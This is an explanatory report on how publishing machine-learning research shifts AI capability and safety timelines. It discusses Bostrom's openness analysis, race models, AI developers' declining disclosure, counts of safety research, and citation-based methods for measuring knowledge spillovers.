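# How Open Publication of Machine-Learning Research Affects AI Capabilities and AI Safety: Measurement and Evidence

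## What open publication does, and how its effect is defined

Open publication in machine learning means making research available to anyone outside the organisation that did it. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It produced the large language models used in today's chatbots and software agents. Companies do much of the leading work, and when one of them publishes a result, it becomes available to rivals, start-ups, universities, governments, criminals and researchers who try to make AI safe. People in the field have long disagreed about whether this leaves the world better or worse prepared for very capable AI. The question is hard to settle partly because "the effect of publication" can mean several things, which have to be defined separately before anyone can measure them.

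### How research becomes public

Most results first appear as a preprint, a paper that its authors post to an online archive without waiting for peer review. A version often follows at a conference, since machine-learning researchers use conferences much as other scientists use journals. Chatham House, a London policy institute, considers this practice and openly shared methods such as the Transformer crucial to how ideas have spread in AI. Google researchers published the Transformer, the neural-network design that most language models build on.

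A paper explains an idea, and its authors may also release code that lets readers run it. With language models, the most valuable thing to release is usually the weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model behaves. Habibi (2025) points out in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that a developer can release these without describing how it trained the model. Habibi reports that training a leading model from scratch took thousands of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars, while adapting a finished one to a new task cost a small fraction of that. Open weights, which anyone may download and run, therefore spare the recipient most of the expense. A system card, which a developer issues alongside a new model, reports what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and which safeguards the developer added, but usually includes little about how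 to build such a model.

Scientific insights, code and model weights help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where people gain most from a publication because they can apply it but could not have discovered its findings themselves. A strong scientific insight helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it. Code matters more to less skilled groups, because skilled ones could write it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train the model.

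The content of the research matters as well as its form. Capability research is work whose main result is a more able or cheaper model. Safety research is work whose main result is a way to understand, test or reduce the harm that AI systems may do. The two compete for the same chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives half its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Those shares are assumptions, but they suggest the imbalance that people in the field have in mind. Plenty of work belongs partly to both categories, such as a method for making a model follow instructions.

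In economics, a knowledge spillover occurs when one party's research benefits others who did not pay for it. Knowledge spills over easily because one laboratory's use of an algorithm does not prevent another from using it. However, the laboratory that paid for the discovery loses the advantage of being the only one to have it.

### Why a company publishes what its rivals can use

Hiring is one reason companies publish their research. Researchers like to publish, partly because published work shows future employers what they can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expected this motive to be strongest among the most talented young researchers, whom companies compete to hire. Scientists in other fields have accepted lower salaries in return for the right to publish.

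*Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) found that firms whose papers drew extra follow-on research (later work that builds on a given result) went on to invest more in science, patent more successfully and keep more of their researchers. The last finding runs against the traditional worry that publication helps a company's scientists leave. The study covers the scientific papers of listed American firms from 1990 to 2012. Good papers attract both outside attention and company money, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the attention. Shvadron therefore used the fact that papers land in particular journal issues more or less by chance, and that a paper gets more readers when it shares an issue with famous authors. Outside interest also helped managers judge which of their own projects were good.

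The direct return on a company's papers looks small by comparison. Firms' own patents cited only 7 percent of their papers. For another 33 percent, the firm's patents cited outside work that had built on the paper. An extreme case is the 1986 discovery of high-temperature superconductors by two IBM researchers. Sixteen IBM patents, worth an estimated $146 million to the company, cite the original paper, and another 563, worth an estimated $1.9 billion, cite the research by outsiders that followed from it. The benefits were larger where the firm owned related patents and had its own research skills. None of this evidence is specifically about AI developers.

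A company that releases a model's weights gives away something it could sell. Habibi describes the choice as a trade-off between immediate revenue and faster improvement with outsiders' help. In Habibi's theory, a small firm chooses revenue because it has few products that a better model would improve. A firm that owns nearly all the relevant products gains little from outsiders' help because its own resources are far greater than theirs. Firms in between have the most reason to release their weights. The release data fit part of this theory. A 10-point lead over the best existing open model, on a 100-point test, was associated with a probability 10 to 11 percentage points lower that the developer would release its own model's weights.

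*Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an online essay about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, applies two theories of why scientists share their results to AI developers. In the philosopher Remco Heesen's theory, scientists publish every intermediate result to get the credit before someone else does. This requires that early steps earn credit at least in proportion to their difficulty, which is probably not true in a race to AGI, where most of the reward goes to whoever completes the last step. In Michael Strevens's theory, a mutual agreement to share raises everyone's chance of success and leaves the odds of coming first unchanged, unless one party learns more from the exchange than another. The essay concludes that developers are unlikely to agree to share everything but could rationally agree to share safety results,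 which seldom decide who wins.

So a company has the weakest private reasons to publish the results that put it ahead, which means that what developers publish is not a random sample of what they know. The leading developers have also become more closed since Bostrom wrote.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom's paper is still the usual starting point on the long-term effects. It uses "openness" as shorthand for promptly and continuously releasing source code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. But a developer can be open about some things and closed about others, and Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately.

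| What the developer is open about | Bostrom's assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and source code | Beneficial in the near term, risky in the last stages of a race | Spreads useful techniques, but brings competitors level |
| Data | Similar to code in many ways | Many data sets serve a single application, and some raise privacy problems |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if little else leaks out with them | Outsiders can use and correct them |
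| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally good | Favours projects whose aims many people share, and builds trust |

Openness should speed up AI in the short run because more people can use what already exists. Over a longer period, open researchers duplicate less work, but companies that cannot profit from their ideas may invest less in developing them. Bostrom therefore thought that a rule forcing everyone to be open could speed up or slow down progress, while a single developer's decision to be more open would probably speed it up somewhat.

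Bostrom gave more weight to the effect on competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the frontier (the most capable models at a given date and the few developers who build them). A close race makes it harder for a developer to be cautious without losing its lead. Suppose a leading developer needs six months to finish and test a safety mechanism after the rest of its system works. With a two-year lead, it can take the time and stay ahead. If its rivals are only a few weeks behind, the delay gives the lead to a developer that may skip the work. Safeguards that make a system slower or less capable create the same problem. Openness can therefore speed progress and tighten a race at once, because a shared method helps every developer but helps those behind the most.

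An experiment gives some support to the last step in this argument. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Such an experiment can show that people take risks to catch up, but not how much risk a company with lawyers and regulators would take. The result is also consistent with a benefit of openness that Bostrom's argument omits, since a follower who catches up through published work has less need to compromise on safety.

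Openness about capabilities raises a related problem because it lets competing teams see who is ahead. In the mathematical model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who also model technology races, point out that public knowledge can instead prevent a dangerous race by keeping a team from wrongly believing that it is behind.

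In Gan's model, complete openness slows the race to develop AI. Developers race through a "takeoff period" that runs from AI able to automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers take 18 months. If all of them publish every capability finding immediately, they take 69 months, the same as under a binding common rule. Developers gain nothing from speed because nobody can get ahead when all work from the same frontier. Each developer's research also raises the danger from everyone's models, so each has to take into account the full hazard it creates.

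Bostrom and Gan disagree less than it seems, because Bostrom also thought that developers would race less if they expected to share the benefits of a rival's success. The effect of openness on racing depends on whether developers can still gain by arriving first. As Gan acknowledges, actual publication comes late and leaves out the most valuable parts, so a developer that publishes this way helps its rivals get close while leaving them a reason to race. Openness may well intensify a race at most levels of sharing and ease it only when developers share nearly everything. However, nobody has observed an industry that open, and Gan's figures in months come from an illustrative scenario.

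Argument alone can't settle whether safety research gains as much from openness as capability research does. Bostrom gave arguments on both sides. Safety researchers tend to publish anyway, so a general move towards openness adds less to their work than to everyone else's. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered contributors. On the other hand, people fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, which makes outside criticism especially valuable. Outsiders may also care more than a company does about a benefit that goes to everybody.

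### Three effects that "redistribution" covers

People sometimes say that publication redistributes knowledge. The word covers three effects, and they can move independently.

The speed of the frontier is how soon the most capable models reach a given level. Publication raises it only if the leading developers learn something they didn't know. Even if publication has no other effect, this speed matters to safety because faster development leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues. In Gan's calibration, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, a month of safety research lowers the danger at every later level by about 8 percent. Reaching a level three months early, with safety research continuing as before, would leave the danger at that level about 30 percent higher.

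The gap between leaders and followers is how far everyone else is behind the frontier. If a developer releases the weights of a model that its main rivals have already surpassed, followers gain a great deal but the frontier hardly moves. A narrower gap can make power less concentrated and let more people check the leaders' claims, but it can also let more people do damage. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, stresses that a release narrows the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced groups while adding to the total capability in circulation, so the narrowing alone is not enough to judge whether the release was a good idea.

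The balance between safety and capabilities is the order in which dangerous abilities and the protections against them arrive, and the time between them. Bostrom calls the policy of managing this order differential technological development. A 2019 version, quoted in the overview *Differential technological development*, recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce existential risks. Bostrom argues that people can influence when a technology arrives and what arrives before it, even if, as critics usually object, whatever can be built will be built eventually. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that do AI research, which might speed up capabilities more than safety because progress in safety is harder to measure.

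A single disclosure can rate well on one of these and badly on another. Publishing a cheap training method might let universities study models they could not otherwise afford and, at the same time, let the leading companies train bigger ones.

### The differential effect

The rest of this report defines the effect of open publication in terms of the balance between safety and capabilities, measured in time. The underlying idea, described in *Superintelligence 29* (a reading-group summary of the last chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*), is that a discovery makes a piece of information available earlier. Someone else would probably have found it later, so the discoverer's contribution is how much sooner it became available.

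Take a milestone, such as the first model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. Let A be the time by which publication brings it forward:

A = (date if the result stays unpublished) − (date if it is published)

One of the two dates is always a counterfactual, that is, what would have happened otherwise, and most of the trouble in measuring A comes from there. Now pair the capability milestone with a safety milestone that answers it, such as a reliable defence against that attack. The differential effect is

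D = A(safety) − A(capabilities).

D is positive when publication brings the protection forward by more than the danger. An invented example shows how it works.

| | If withheld | If published | Brought forward by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability milestone | month 24 | month 21 | 3 months |
| Safety milestone | month 30 | month 26 | 4 months |
| Gap between them | 6 months | 5 months | D = 4 − 3 = +1 month |

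The gap shrinks by exactly D, by definition. If the dangerous capability arrives before the protection, publication cuts the time the world spends without that protection from six months to five.

The dangerous capability nevertheless arrives three months sooner, in month 21 instead of month 24. The protection arrives four months sooner, in month 26 instead of month 30. Whether the earlier protection makes up for the earlier danger depends on things that D leaves out. Legislatures and international negotiators have three months less to prepare, and publication does not make them work faster. If most of the harm happens in the first weeks after a capability appears, shortening the wait for protection from six months to five helps little. The answer also depends on values. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people now alive and finds that for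 them even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting in return for earlier benefits. Somebody who gives equal weight to future generations would consider the loss of those three months much more serious.

Reports of D should therefore always include the two advances it is calculated from. A publication that brought safety forward by one month without bringing capabilities forward would also have a D of +1, and hardly anyone would object to it. D also depends on the choice of milestones. The same paper can have a positive D for cyberattacks and a negative one for biological weapons, if defenders can use it against the first but not the second.

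Researchers seldom observe A directly. They count papers, citations or people and report percentages, which can mislead. Suppose that after a release, safety output rises from 10 units a year to 15 and capability output from 100 to 120. The gap between them has widened from 90 units to 105, although the release appears to favour safety in percentage terms, because safety grew by 50 percent and capabilities by 20 percent. If every unit of capability work creates something new for safety researchers to examine, the yearly backlog is now larger than before.

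The percentage increase is a better guide than the absolute difference if the safety milestone needs a fixed amount of work, regardless of how much capability research is done. In that case, a 50 percent higher rate of work cuts the remaining time by a third. Calculating D from either figure requires knowing how much work each milestone still needs and whether capability research keeps adding to the safety researchers' task. Studies that count publications rarely measure either.

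### Why rediscovery limits what secrecy can achieve

A cannot exceed the rediscovery lag, which is the time until others would have found an unpublished result themselves. Suppose a developer finds a better training method today and keeps it secret, and its rivals find the same method eight months later. They can then do everything they would have done if they had read about it today, so secrecy has delayed them by at most eight months. The delay is probably shorter, since they will have bought more chips and made progress on other things in the meantime. In the example above, publication brought the capability milestone forward by three months, which is possible only if the rediscovery lag was at least three months.

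Bostrom used this reasoning to defend openness in 2017. He argued that if the dangerous stage of AI was still far off, most of what developers published then "would have diffused widely anyway" before that stage arrived, and a project could begin open and close later. This defence weakens as that stage comes nearer. Bostrom also acknowledged that a developer that reserves the right to close later cannot credibly promise to share the eventual benefits.

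The lag differs between groups, which matters a good deal for D. Shevlane and Dafoe list ways that someone who wants to misuse a result might get it even if its discoverers don't publish it: by discovering it independently, getting it from other would-be attackers, or reading another research group's publication. They also consider whether defenders could get the result without its discoverers publishing it. Commey models this by assuming that each group obtains a substitute for a withheld AI model at its own average rate, through its own research, theft, leaks or a competitor's release. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. After one year of secrecy, roughly 39 percent of these adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would still lack the capability, so secrecy would have held back defenders more.

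The same could happen with safety research. Suppose rival companies would rediscover a withheld method in two months, while university safety researchers, who have fewer people and chips, would need ten. Publishing it can speed up the rivals by at most two months and the safety researchers by as much as ten. If the lags were reversed, the rivals could gain up to ten months and the safety researchers at most two. Commey gives a case in which release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders because the defenders would soon have had it anyway. Even a favourable comparison of lags does not settle whether to publish, because in Commey's model opportunistic wrongdoers with no other route to the capability gain almost all of it from a release.

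Developers often use short rediscovery lags as an excuse to publish, arguing that someone else will soon publish the same result, so their own decision makes no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe object that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This objection is strong when the other researcher would publish using the same excuse, because the lag is then short only as long as everybody reasons this way. It is weaker when a rival would make the discovery independently and keep it private. Delays can also accumulate across results. If each of ten results builds on the one before, and rivals need two months to rediscover each, withholding all ten could delay rivals by up to twenty months, even though withholding any one alone would delay them by no more than two.

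Nobody can observe the rediscovery lag for a published result, because publication ends the search. Researchers usually measure the replication lag instead, which is the time between a frontier result and another developer matching it. A rival that matches a result in four months may have worked from a published paper, or may have known only that the result was possible. Either would make the replication lag shorter than the time the rival would have needed without that help.

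## How much AI developers disclose

Estimating the effects of publication requires knowing how much developers publish. The ideal measure would be the share of a developer's discoveries in a year that became public, with each discovery weighted by its value for building a better or safer model. But outsiders see only the discoveries that became public. Researchers therefore count what they can see: papers that link to code, papers with company authors or company funding, models released with their training code, and facts that developers have revealed about their models. Some of these counts show AI research becoming far more open over the past decade, and others show it becoming less open.

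### Papers at the main conferences

The largest count, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), covers 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to check each paper for seven things that help another team repeat the work, such as code, data and a description of the hardware. Among the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, the share with open code rose from 13 to 69 percent, and the share using open data sets from 68 to 91 percent.

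Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as having open code if its text mentioned a link to the code, without checking whether the link worked or the code was complete. In an earlier test that they cite, researchers could run the code of only 48.3 percent of the computer-science papers that shared it. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose findings another team could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 percent, but they took their success rates from attempts to reproduce just 22 papers. Those attempts succeeded for six of the seven papers with both code and data, and for five of the 15 with data alone. The upward trend is convincing, but the actual percentages could be quite different from these estimates.

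Conference rules seem to have had little to do with the trend. Four of the five conferences introduced a checklist of details that authors should report, but researchers had already started sharing more by then. After the checklists were introduced, improvement sped up in only 15 of 35 combinations of conference and item, which is no better than chance.

The share of papers at these conferences with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found a similar rise and fall in industry funding. At ten conferences, the share of papers acknowledging such funding grew from under 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then slipped to 9 percent in 2022, when the data end. These figures are lower bounds, since a paper can have industry support without acknowledging it. They also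 exclude NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, which was missing from the database.

Neither decline proves that companies published fewer papers. The five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' data published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so companies' share would have fallen by 45 percent even if they had published the same number of papers in both years. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large firms may also be moving to their own channels, where OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral already publish most of their work. Conference counts exclude reports on company websites, however much those reports disclose.

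### How the frontier closed

OpenAI reduced what it released about its language models in stages. In February 2019 it described how it had built GPT-2 but held back the weights of the largest version until November because it feared misuse. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights, also called parameters) and the make-up of its training data, which saved imitators some trial and error. But outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model without giving them a copy of it. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and design, its hardware, and the computing power, data and method used to train it. OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons.

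OpenAI stopped releasing its models before it stopped explaining how to build them. The second step has more effect on how fast frontier AI advances, because well-funded rivals can train their own models once they know the method.

Google DeepMind, which had published far more than OpenAI, followed later. In April 2025 the journalists Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that it had tightened its review of papers before publication, with a six-month hold on research it considered strategic on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative-AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite the Financial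 Times article to help explain the drop.

Secrecy is unlikely to account for the whole drop. Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, and universities have much less reason than companies do to hide results from competitors. Gaps in the database may explain part of it. Google DeepMind had also taken on a product, the Gemini models, and researchers who work on a product write fewer papers even when they are free to publish.

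The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, draws on a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. Companies built 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, and universities built one. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 and made it open source for four. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source training code were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

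This nondisclosure distorts the statistics on model size. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while training compute, which outsiders can estimate without the developer's help, has kept rising. Someone relying only on the disclosed figures might conclude that models had stopped growing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed comparison of companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023. They score each developer on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build its main model, the model itself and what happens once people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

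| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Meta's score roughly halved, from 60 to 31. However, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. That edition also added companies, including xAI, which tied for the lowest score at 14. Much of the 2024 average was due to a change of method. Companies submitted their own reports that year and revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, so a company could lose points by putting in less effort as well as by withholding more. Some of the decline in disclosure is still clear. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and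 energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The total score can be a misleading guide to knowledge spillovers. Many of the points cover topics such as usage policies, data protection and economic effects, which the public may have good reason to know about but which would not help a rival build a model. IBM, which is not at the frontier, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, although anyone can download and study their open models. A rival would probably learn more from the weights of a strong model than from full disclosure about a weaker one.

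The indicators on training data and computing power come closest to covering what a rival wants to know, and Wan and colleagues found companies especially secretive about both. Regulation has so far had little visible effect on disclosure in these two areas. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

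Companies disclose more about tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately reports how far its training data overlap with the test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from a model having seen the answers. Independent testers might fill some of these gaps, but they often depend on the developer for access. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (described in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

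### Why the average paper can become more open as the frontier closes

The conference counts and the company measures are compatible, because every frontier developer could stop publishing with little effect on the average conference paper. The main conferences publish thousands of papers a year, and only a handful of companies build the leading models.

Withholding papers can raise the share of published papers that include code. Suppose universities publish 900 papers in a year, 540 of them with code, and companies publish 100, 20 of them with code. Then 560 of the 1,000 papers, or 56 percent, have code. The next year, the universities' numbers stay the same, but the companies publish only their 20 papers with code and keep the other 80 secret. The share with code rises to 560 of 920, or 61 percent. The field looks more open by this measure, although outsiders have 80 fewer papers to read.

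This effect cannot explain a rise from 13 to 69 percent, because companies would have had to write most of the papers in 2014. University researchers do share far more code than they used to. But the example shows why the average paper is a poor measure of how open frontier developers are.

The company papers that still appear fit the same pattern. Since 2018, papers with industry authors have tended to supply more of Coakley and colleagues' seven items than purely academic ones, mostly because they more often report details such as how the researchers split their data for training and testing. But academic papers shared code more often at all five conferences in 2024. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still submit may be "essentially academic research", with code that no longer gives them a competitive edge.

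### Safety's share of published research

Counts of safety research depend heavily on the definition of safety. Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers they studied as research on safety and reliability. After they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, such research made up 12 percent of the universities' papers and 16 percent of the companies' (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI).

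They reached those figures in two steps. First they kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a list that included "safety" and "alignment" but also "evaluation", "testing", "privacy" and "trust". About half of all papers passed. They then used a language model to filter out papers that weren't really about safety or reliability, which removed most of them. The first step alone would have given a share about four times as high.

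| What counts as safety research | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any word from the list in the title or abstract | About 50 percent overall |
| A word from the list, and a language model agrees | 12 percent at universities, 16 percent at companies |
| Keywords for selected risks and sensitive uses, such as misinformation, medicine and finance | 6 percent at universities, 4 percent at companies |

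The last row comes from a separate keyword search and includes papers that the model did not classify as safety research, but it reverses the order of the two groups. Companies appear to do more safety research than universities if the definition includes all work on testing and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), and less if it includes only these dangers and settings.

Even the middle row counts too many papers as safety research if safety has to be a paper's main result. Strauss and colleagues include performance benchmarks, and their alignment category covers work that makes models "functional" and "helpful", which could equally count as capability research. A stricter definition would lower both percentages. But the researchers left out system cards, where companies publish many of their safety tests. The sample covers only generative AI research at eleven prominent institutions,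 so neither percentage describes AI research as a whole.

Counting papers also gives rarely cited and widely cited papers equal weight. The six universities produced more safety papers than the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities did. A few company papers can therefore matter more to other safety researchers than one would expect from the paper counts.

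### What the published record leaves out

All these measures tend to miss the results that put a company ahead, because those are the ones it has the least reason to publish. Suppose a company makes 100 discoveries in a year, and ten of them account for half of the improvement in its models. If it publishes only the other 90, it has disclosed 90 percent of its discoveries but half of their value. A count of papers would make the company look very open, especially to outsiders, who normally don't know that the ten secret results exist.

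The published record understates private work, probably by more at frontier AI companies than at universities, which have few commercial secrets to protect. Publication delays widen the gap, because a paper held for six months describes what the company knew at least six months before the paper appeared.

Selective publication can distort safety's share of research too. If companies published 160 safety papers and 840 others, safety's published share would be 16 percent. But if those were all of their safety work and only half of everything else, the true share would be 160 out of 1,840, or about 9 percent. Growing secrecy about capabilities could therefore raise safety's published share without anyone doing more safety research. The published share could also be too low, since Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have financial reasons not to publicise findings that might put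 off customers or attract regulators.

However, several companies may know the same unpublished result. For example, each may have found a training method independently or learned it from people it hired. The method would then be absent from the published record, even though it gave none of those companies an advantage over the others.

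## Tracing knowledge flows through citations

Publication counts measure how much developers disclose, but not who learns from it. Citation linkage is meant to identify who learns by treating references between papers or patents as traces of knowledge flow. If a paper on cheaper training cites an earlier paper on how neural networks store facts, the later researchers presumably knew of the earlier work and may have used it. Economists developed the method on patents and soon realised that a citation count means little without an estimate of how many citations there would have been if nobody had learned anything.

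### Matched controls

Patents list the earlier inventions they build on or differ from. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, used these lists to ask whether inventors learn more from people nearby. Counting local citations would not have answered this, because industries cluster geographically. Chip patents, for example, mostly cite other chip patents, and chip makers are concentrated in a few places, so many citations would be local even if neighbours never learned from each other.

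Jaffe and colleagues therefore compared each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same technical field and about the same date that did not cite the original. The share of controls from the original's area is the "control frequency", the rate of local matches that geographic clustering alone would produce. If 20 percent of citing patents came from the same city as the patent they cite, and 8 percent of the controls did too, only the difference of 12 percentage points would be evidence of local learning. They found that citing patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the original more often than the controls did. The result was clearest for metropolitan areas, and it faded as the cited patents aged.

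The answer depends on how closely the controls resemble the citing patents. If they are matched only by the broad field of computing, a processor patent may get a keyboard patent as its control, and a local cluster of processor firms will then look like local learning. A later study, *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, applied the design to patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006 and followed each group for ten years. It chose the controls using several measures of technical similarity.

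Citation studies of AI research need the same precaution. Suppose 40 percent of the papers that cite a new training method are about safety. If 40 percent of similar papers that don't cite it are also about safety, the figure only reflects what people in that area work on and isn't evidence that the method is unusually useful to safety researchers.

### From public grants to private patents

Patents also cite scientific papers, so researchers can trace published research into commercial use. These references are hard to match to papers because patent applicants write them in any form they like, often abbreviating journal names and leaving out titles. Marx and Fuegi (2019), in *Reliance on Science in Patenting*, collected 36 million references to documents other than patents from the front pages of American patents granted between 1947 and 2018. Many were to unscientific material such as product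 brochures or manuals, and in a random sample of ten, only six were to scientific articles. A matching program linked about 16.7 million references to particular papers. Marx and Fuegi estimate that it can find up to 93 percent of the true links, with at least 99 percent of its matches correct.

A patent's references to papers are better evidence of learning than its references to other patents. Patent examiners add as many as 40 percent of the citations to patents, and the inventors may never have seen those patents. Examiners add only about 4 percent of the citations to papers. However, leaving out relevant earlier work can put a patent at risk, so applicants have a reason to list too much. One examiner told Marx and Fuegi that some firms routinely list hundreds of references, and sometimes thousands.

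The front page of a patent also omits some of the citations in its text. In *Reliance on Science by Inventors*, Marx and Fuegi (2020) extracted nearly 16 million citations from the full text of American and European patents. Applicants were less likely to cite their own work in the text than on the front page, and less likely to copy references from one patent to the next. When Marx and Fuegi repeated two published studies with these citations included, they found a stronger connection between academic science and commercial invention. The final version of their front-page data, described in *Reliance on science* (Marx and Fuegi, 2020), covers patents worldwide and gives each link a confidence score, so users can decide how many doubtful matches to accept.

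Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, linked grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the papers those grants supported, and the papers to the patents that cited them. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, summarises a related study of 365,380 NIH grants. Only 8.4 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 31 percent produced research that private-sector patents cited.

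A citation can't show that a grant caused a patent, because the NIH may fund fields that are about to flourish anyway. Azoulay and colleagues therefore took advantage of the NIH's funding cutoff. The NIH ranks applications by score and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so on average half of those in a narrow band around it should succeed. If a research area has 20 applications in the band and 13 succeed instead of the expected 10, it gets a windfall that has little to do with its prospects. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 additional private-sector patents. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so a study of only the intended disease would have missed them.

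The figure of 2.7 is a net increase, because Azoulay and colleagues also counted private patents in the affected areas that cited no NIH research, in case public money had replaced research that companies would have done themselves. Publication in AI could also displace research, if a laboratory drops a project because someone else has published the answer.

In this design, the citations show where the research had effects, and the windfalls provide the counterfactual. Changes in patent law have given economists other natural experiments. Studies that trace citations in AI usually lack one, so they can show that a developer used a published method but not whether the developer would have found it independently two months later.

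### Learning from rivals and losing sales to them

A company can learn from a rival's research and also lose customers because of it, but citations capture only the learning. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the two effects by using the fact that companies don't always compete with the firms they can learn from. *Innovation Policies* (Van Reenen, 2022) gives examples from computing, with closeness scored from 0 to 1. IBM is close in technology to both Intel (0.76) and Apple (0.64), but its products overlap somewhat with Apple's (0.32) and hardly at all with Intel's (0.01).

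The measure of technical closeness uses the share of each firm's patents in each of 426 technology classes. If Tᵢₖ is the share of firm i's patents in class k, the closeness of firms i and j is

TECHᵢⱼ = Σₖ TᵢₖTⱼₖ ÷ √(Σₖ Tᵢₖ² × Σₖ Tⱼₖ²)

The closeness of two firms equals 1 if they divide their patents among patent classes in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. A firm with half its patents in software and half in chips has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm with only software patents.

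The next step is to add up the research of all the other firms, giving more weight to the closer ones. If Gⱼ is the research spending that firm j has accumulated, the pool of research that firm i might learn from is

SPILLTECHᵢ = Σⱼ TECHᵢⱼ × Gⱼ

If Apple, Motorola and Intel had each accumulated $10 billion of research, they would together add $18.7 billion to IBM's pool, because their closeness to IBM is 0.64, 0.47 and 0.76. A second pool, SPILLSIC, measures closeness by firms' shares of sales in each industry instead of their shares of patents in each technology class, so it gives more weight to competitors. The same three firms would add only $3.4 billion to SPILLSIC, nearly all of it from Apple.

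The regression relates a firm's results to both pools at once:

ln Y = φ₁ ln G + φ₂ ln SPILLTECH + φ₃ ln SPILLSIC + firm effect + year effect + error

Y can be the firm's market value, productivity, patents or own research spending. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the year effect accounts for booms and slumps. In data on listed American firms from 1981 to 2001, φ₂ was 0.381 and φ₃ was −0.083 when Y was market value relative to the firm's assets. A 10 percent larger technology pool was therefore associated with a market value about 3.7 percent higher, and a 10 percent larger pool of competitors' research with a market value about 0.8 percent lower. When Y was productivity, φ₂ was 0.191 and φ₃ was close to zero. This makes sense if competitors' research takes away a firm's customers without making the firm worse at production.

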